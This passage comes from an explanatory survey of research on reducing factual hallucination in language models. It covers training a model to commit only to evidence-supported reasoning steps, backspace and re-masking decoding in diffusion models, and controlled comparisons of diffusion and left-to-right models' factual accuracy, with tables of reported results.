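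These comparisons don't isolate reasoning, because the paired models also differ in their training. Developers trained the reasoning models mostly on mathematics and code, which may have made them less reliable about facts. In *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 58 sources and found no well-matched comparison in which a single change both improved reasoning and made a model less reliable about facts. They also cite evidence that letting the same model reason for longer can improve its recall. On SALT's tasks, reasoning raised accuracy but made confidence scores worse at ranking correct items above incorrect ones, so the remaining errors may be harder to find.

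One response is to reward the reasoning as well as the answer. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) describes a method that scores each sentence of the reasoning by whether the evidence supports it, and adds a score for the final answer.

### Committing only to reliable steps

Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Only Say What You Know*, leave the reasoning free to explore but train the model to be selective about what reaches the answer. They prepared the training data as follows:

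1. A model reasons about a question and answers it. The 5,000 questions came from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations.
2. VeriScore checks the claims in each step of the reasoning against search results.
3. If the share of supported claims in a step is above a threshold, the program labels the step "reliable", and otherwise "unreliable". Thresholds of 40% to 50% worked best. Steps without checkable claims get a separate label.
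4. GPT-5 rewrites the answer so that its facts come only from reliable steps. It may drop or soften other claims but must not add any.
5. The model trains on the labelled reasoning followed by the rewritten answer.

After training, the model writes the labels itself, without searching. For Kordahl, it might mark a step about her work in botany as reliable and one about her birth year as unreliable, then leave the year out. This resembles the flagging and deletion in ordinary self-revision, except that the model does both within a single response and has learned from outside evidence which of its steps tend to be wrong.

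In a check of 1,000 training answers, GPT-5's rewriting raised the average share of supported claims from 67.8% to 79.8%. In 96% of cases, everything in the rewritten answer came from the original reasoning and answer.

The next table gives averages over five sets of questions. Recall and F1 follow the formulas for F1@K.

| Model | Precision before | Precision after | Recall before | Recall after | F1 before | F1 after |
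|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 55.1 | 64.1 | 75.0 | 68.7 | 60.6 | 63.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.2 | 70.8 | 79.4 | 73.1 | 65.6 | 69.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 62.7 | 72.5 | 79.9 | 78.8 | 67.5 | 73.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.9 | 70.4 | 67.7 | 79.0 | 61.5 | 71.8 |

Precision rose by 7 to 11 points. Recall fell in the Qwen models, but a second stage of training, guided by the 14-billion-parameter model, recovered more than half of the loss in the smaller two. Recall rose by 11 points in the Llama model, so its improvement can't come only from omitting claims.

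The Qwen models' final answers became 56% to 63% shorter, while their reasoning shrank by only 3% to 13%. Recall probably understates how much detail the answers lost. Its target, K, is the median number of supported claims in other answers to similar questions, so an answer that starts with twice K supported claims can lose half of them and still score 100%.

The labels affect the answers. When Luo and colleagues changed some labels from unreliable to reliable, the answers became longer, and the opposite change made them shorter. Training on the rewritten answers without labels also improved the model, but less. Without labels, Qwen3-14B's average F1 was 69.7, about two points above the original model, compared with 73.1 with labels.

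Giving the models retrieved documents helped far more with obscure facts than the new training did. On biographies, Qwen3-8B's F1 rose from 39.9 to 49.7 with the training and to 84.4 with documents alone. On FAVA, a set of more general questions, either method raised it from 71.2 to about 73. Better selection seems to be enough when the model already knows most of the answer, but biographies need facts it doesn't have.

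Luo and colleagues also trained models with the rewards from the two earlier studies, but got much weaker results than those studies had reported. With the all-or-nothing reward, the precision of Qwen3-8B's biographies fell from 30.7% to 29.6%, whereas Chen, Asai and colleagues had reported a rise from 23.8% to 54.2%. The training questions and fact-checking models differed, and researchers often tune their own method more carefully than the methods they compare it with. The size of these gains therefore depends a lot on the setup.

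### Taking tokens back

A reasoning model can reject a claim, but the rejected words stay in its reasoning, where they can still influence later tokens. Some systems delete these words. A backspace action is an extra token that removes the one before it, so a model trained to use it could write "born in 1934", erase the year and continue from "born in". Other systems leave the model unchanged, and the program that picks the tokens returns to an earlier point in the text. Huang describes how such programs use the model's confidence, or how far the text has drifted from its source, to determine when to go back.

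How far back a model revises matters because, if it has started writing about the wrong person, changing the next few words only produces a fluent sentence about that person. Deleting the name can change the subject. Huang adds that a fair comparison must give both methods the same amount of computation, because a system that can revisit its choices gets extra chances to be right.

Diffusion language models drop the left-to-right order. They start with a row of blanks, called masks, and predict all the missing tokens at once, using the words on both sides. At each step the program fills in some blanks, usually those with the most confident predictions, and the model predicts the rest again. In principle, such a model could fill in Kordahl's age at her doctorate first and then a birth year that fits it.

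Filling blanks in any order doesn't by itself allow revision. As *NAVIRA* (2026) explains, the diffusion models LLaDA and Dream normally keep a token once they have filled it in. An early mistake can therefore spread to later predictions, much as it does in left-to-right writing. The ReMDM method can turn any token back into a mask, but it picks tokens at random, so it may erase correct tokens and leave wrong ones.

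### Re-masking step by step

Yao (2026), in *Remask, Don't Replace*, introduced a more selective method that needs no extra training. After each step that fills in blanks, it does the following:

1. Take every token that an earlier step filled in. Leave out the prompt and the tokens from the latest step.
2. Look up the probability that the model now gives each of these tokens, with the rest of the text as it stands.
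3. Flag tokens with a probability below 70%, unless the method has already re-masked that position three times.
4. If this flags more than half of the tokens under review, keep only the least probable ones, up to that limit.
5. Turn the flagged tokens back into masks and let the next steps fill them in again.

The limits in steps 3 and 4 stop the process from erasing and rewriting the same words forever.

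LLaDA2.1 instead replaces a doubtful token immediately, provided the model gives a different token a probability above 50%. Suppose a draft gives Kordahl's birth year as 1934 and her age as 27 when she finished her doctorate in 1958. If the model now gives 1931 a probability of 45% and 1934 a probability of 10%, LLaDA2.1 keeps 1934, but Yao's method erases it. Erasing the false year also stops it from influencing other predictions, and the model can use the doctorate year and her age to fill in 1931.

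If the draft instead gives her age as 24, the false year fits the text. Its probability may then stay above 70%, in which case the method keeps it, even though the model can change any token. The probability of a true year could also fall below 70% because nothing nearby helps to predict it, and the model might then replace it with a false one.

Yao's results fit this limitation. Re-masking outperformed LLaDA2.1's own replacement rule on 15 of 17 tests of the 16-billion-parameter version. It raised accuracy from 89.6% to 91.2% on school word problems and from 76.8% to 80.5% on 164 programming tasks. On TriviaQA, accuracy rose from 53.18% to 53.24%, a net gain of about 11 correct answers out of 17,944. TriviaQA answers averaged only nine tokens, so there was little surrounding text to expose an error. Re-masking required two to three times as many runs of the model.

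### Are diffusion models more accurate?

Few studies have directly compared the factual accuracy of diffusion models and left-to-right models. Guo and Tan (2026), in *Lost in Diffusion*, describe theirs as the first controlled comparison. They paired the diffusion model LLaDA-8B with Llama-3-8B, which has a similar design and size. They paired a second diffusion model, Dream-7B, with Qwen2.5-7B, which is a closer match because Dream's developers started from Qwen's trained weights. All four were base models. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the answers, and its judgments agreed with human labels 84% to 91% of the time, depending on the task.

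| Measure | Llama-3-8B | LLaDA-8B (diffusion) | Qwen2.5-7B | Dream-7B (diffusion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answers that were wrong, excluding refusals | 85.9% | 95.1% | 89.1% | 92.5% |
| Claims supported in long answers | 40.8% | 27.1% | 37.6% | 34.5% |
| Invented names treated as real | 73.4% | 87.1% | 94.1% | 98.5% |

The diffusion models did worse on all three measures, though the gap was smaller in the closer pair. Guo and Tan partly blame the lack of a good way to revise earlier tokens, but they did not test any of the newer re-masking methods, so this explanation is untested. For long answers, the diffusion models also filled in up to 1,024 tokens as one block, which they had not been trained to do. This may have made them look worse than they are in normal use.

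Dream's long answers improved steadily as the number of steps rose from 128 to 1,024, but LLaDA's F1 stayed at about 0.27. LLaDA mostly filled in its text from left to right, although it can generate text in other orders.

Diffusion models also made unusual errors. They sometimes filled in a common number or programming word far ahead and then generated an unrelated passage leading up to it. Annotators found such changes of subject in 58% of the faulty Dream outputs they labelled and 38% of LLaDA's.

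Results for post-trained assistants were mixed. LLaDA2.0-mini treated 39% of invented names as real, against 80% for Ling-mini-2.0, the left-to-right model it came from. But many of its refusals used the same few phrases, so it may have learned to refuse more often rather than to distinguish invented names from real ones. In long answers, about a third of each model's claims had support, but LLaDA2.0-mini's recall was 44%, compared with 65% for Ling-mini-2.0.

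Results are similarly mixed for models that describe images. *Reliability Challenges in Diffusion Vision-Language Models* (2026) measured how often captions mention objects that are not in the picture. Dream-VL, a diffusion model, had the lowest rate of the models tested, with 11.7% of the objects it mentioned missing from the picture, compared with 14.0% for the left-to-right Qwen2.5-VL-7B. But another diffusion model, Dimple, did worse than a left-to-right model trained on the same data, and it mentioned fewer missing objects when it generated its captions from left to right.
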